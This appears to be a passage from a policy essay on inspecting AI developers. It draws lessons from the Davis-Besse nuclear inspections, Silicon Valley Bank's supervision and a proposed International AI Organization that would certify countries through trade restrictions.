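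A FirstEnergy official also said that in 2000 he had shown an inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector didn't remember them, but told GAO that he wouldn't have thought them significant and would have assumed that the company would clean the lid before restarting. The inspectors never passed their observations to a specialist who might have understood them. An inspector at Larkfield could make the same mistake by not reporting a rise in the filter's failure rate from 1% to 4% because the limit was 5%. Permanent inspectors need to report trends as well as breaches to experts who can interpret them.

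Davis-Besse also shows the danger of trusting a good record. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it asked fewer questions and did fewer inspections. Its regional office was concentrating on plants with known problems, and the senior engineer post for Davis-Besse was vacant for most of a year from June 1997 and again from September 1999 to May 2000. GAO doubted that filling the vacancies would have been enough, since a large plant produces several hundred problem reports a month.

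The NRC also hesitated to stop the reactor. After another plant found cracked tubes, the agency asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of 2001 or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March, and they agreed on mid-February. The NRC had no guidance for such a decision. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even its low estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted. An AI regulator could avoid some of this bargaining by deciding beforehand which findings require a developer to pause a service.

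In 1997, the NRC set a seven-year limit on inspectors' postings to stop them from growing too close to a plant. It raised the limit to ten years in September 2025 (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025). NRC staff believed that other safeguards would reveal any loss of objectivity. The Office of the Inspector General had earlier found the agency's guidance on postings inconsistent and warned that this could create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

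In March 2026, the NRC announced changes that cut routine inspection hours by 38%, citing 25 years of improving performance across the industry. That record is much stronger evidence than one plant's good rating, but a particular plant could still be getting worse. One NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found problems the plants had missed, some of them significant.

### Examiners at banks

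The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises American banks with national charters. Since October 2025, it has had separate groups for large and global, regional and midsize, and community banks (OCC, 2025). The large and global group covers banks with more than $500 billion in assets or a foreign parent, according to American Banker's *OCC reverts to tiered bank supervision, reversing earlier move*. A 2025 job advertisement for an examiner in charge required the examiner to work full-time at the assigned bank (*Supervisory NBE (Examiner-In-Charge), NB-570-VII.2*, copied on federalgovernmentjobs.us).

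The OCC is much larger than any AI inspectorate. In 2023, it had 3,509 employees, 63.8% of them examiners, according to ICBA's *OCC* (2023), a summary by a trade association for small banks. It assigned 31% of its examiners, about 690 people, to large banks and 56.4% to midsize and community banks. The OCC gets 95% of its revenue from charges on the institutions it supervises, so a bank pays for its examiner but doesn't choose one. However, a bank can get a different regulator by switching to a state charter, much as a shipowner can change flags.

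The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows that regular supervision can fail even when supervisors find the problems. The Federal Reserve was the bank's main federal supervisor. The bank's loans and investments exposed it to rising interest rates, and it depended on uninsured deposits that customers could withdraw quickly. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

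When the Federal Reserve reviewed the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, it found that supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They didn't issue a formal finding until November 2022, and the bank failed before they could finish lowering its rating. It had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings at the time, three times the average for similar banks, according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The Federal Reserve partly blamed a supervisory approach of seeking consensus and gathering more evidence while the bank deteriorated. It acknowledged that reviews after the 2008 financial crisis had already criticised supervisors for not always demanding quick corrections.

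The bank's old record also misled its supervisors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, and a new supervisory team took over in 2021. The team assumed that the bank was well managed because it had earned a good rating when it was smaller, which made a downgrade harder. Inspectors could make a similar mistake if they carried Larkfield's rating over from version 4.1 to a far more capable version 5.

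Silicon Valley Bank had also failed its own tests of whether it could meet sudden withdrawals. It sometimes changed the assumptions behind its risk measurements instead of reducing the risks. Larkfield would be doing the same if it raised the threshold in its framework after a model failed. A supervisor working at Larkfield might learn of such a change before it took effect, but would need the authority to object.

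### Supervising the few and sampling the many

Inspection of AI companies could reasonably be divided along the lines of the banking system. Government inspectors would work permanently at the few companies that train the most advanced models. Many more, smaller firms adapt those models or build products on them, and inspectors would use compliance history to choose which of these to inspect.

Permanent supervision of the largest developers wouldn't need a huge staff. Assigning 20 inspectors to each of six companies would take 120 people, close to the number of resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. At $400,000 each, they would cost $48 million a year. That is almost five times the budget of the federal government's AI testing centre, but developers could pay it through a compulsory charge, as banks do. Finding the people would be harder, since the field is small and AI companies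 compete for the same researchers. Inspectors would also need to rotate between companies, with specialists available to all of them.

Sampling works much better for smaller firms. Suppose they together run 2,000 deployments, 5% of which lack a working filter. Inspectors who checked a random sample of 200 would find about ten without one and could estimate that the true share was probably between 2% and 8%. They could also learn which traits went with failures and use them to build a risk profile like the one for ships. They wouldn't have to retest the underlying model's abilities at firms that hadn't retrained it.

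A small AI company should come under permanent supervision when it starts a training run above a set size. Silicon Valley Bank grew quickly enough to face stricter rules in 2021, but those rules gave it a long transition period. A small AI company could train a much more powerful model in months, so waiting for its revenue to grow could leave its most dangerous model unsupervised.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

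Even excellent inspectors have little power over a developer in another country. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would check whether each country had adopted agreed minimum standards and could enforce them on its companies. National regulators would continue to inspect the companies.

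The proposal draws on three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee aviation, and the United States can ban a country's airlines if that country falls short. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits governments on shipping, and foreign ports may refuse or detain a country's ships if it fails to comply. The Financial Action Task Force examines whether countries have passed laws against money laundering and whether they enforce them, and it publicly lists those with weak controls.

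Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing system that certified countries might have to run. Models trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations (a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53) would need licences, as would the companies that train them and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The thresholds would change as technology improved. Smaller countries could avoid the cost of building an agency by asking the international organisation to monitor companies for them.

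Trade restrictions would enforce certification. Member countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to them. Countries often leave it to others to punish a violator, because punishing one also hurts the country that does it. Trager and colleagues suggest making the restrictions a condition of certification, so that they would apply automatically and a government would have to make an effort to avoid them.

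Suppose Larkfield is based in a country that loses its certificate because its regulator has stopped inspecting anyone. Customers in member countries would have to stop using Larkfield's model, even if all its filters worked. This is harsh on a careful developer, much as a flag's poor record is harsh on a well-kept ship, but it would give Larkfield a strong reason to press its government for a competent regulator. Larkfield would also gain less from moving to a country with lax rules, because it would lose access to the main markets.

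Leaving inspections to national regulators also helps protect secrets. Governments with advanced AI industries would be reluctant to let international inspectors examine their companies' models, since some inspectors might pass what they learned to rivals. Trager and colleagues admit that secrecy would still be a problem, because an international body may need to know about the latest techniques to set sensible standards, and a country may refuse to share them. That country could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason, but other countries would then have less reason to accept it.

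Powerful countries also have different interests in AI. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, while still giving other countries a say. A smaller group of allies could start sooner and would trust each other more, but countries outside it might see its standards as illegitimate. The strict version of the plan is also fragile, because if one of the largest markets left, others might drop their trade restrictions too.

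The restrictions would have to survive a challenge under world trade law, which allows exceptions for safety and national security. A World Trade Organization panel would probably weigh the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributed to it, how much it restricted trade, and whether a less restrictive one was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the restrictions would probably pass if they were effective. Their effectiveness would depend largely on whether customs officials could tell which products used uncertified AI. A car designed with the help of a banned model looks like any other car, and a company can send the model across a border as a file.

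Shipping suggests that evasion would be common. The Global Maritime Forum cites an estimate that more than 1,600 of the world's roughly 7,500 oil tankers have carried oil in breach of sanctions. If governments struggle to stop ships that can be hundreds of metres long, they will find it harder to stop files from being transferred. They could control advanced chips more easily, because chips are physical and few companies make them.

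As evidence that the approach can work, Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But aircraft, engines and air traffic control also improved over that period, so the figures can't show how much the audits contributed. The share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, which is more direct evidence that countries respond to this kind of pressure. It doesn't show that money laundering fell, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is hard to measure.

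Auditors reviewing a government can also miss what its inspectors fail to do. An AI certifier could have its own staff retest a small random sample of deployments in each country, as ports do with foreign ships, but this would revive the fear of espionage that the proposal is meant to avoid. Retesting only models already on public sale would limit that risk but leave internal prototypes to the national regulator.
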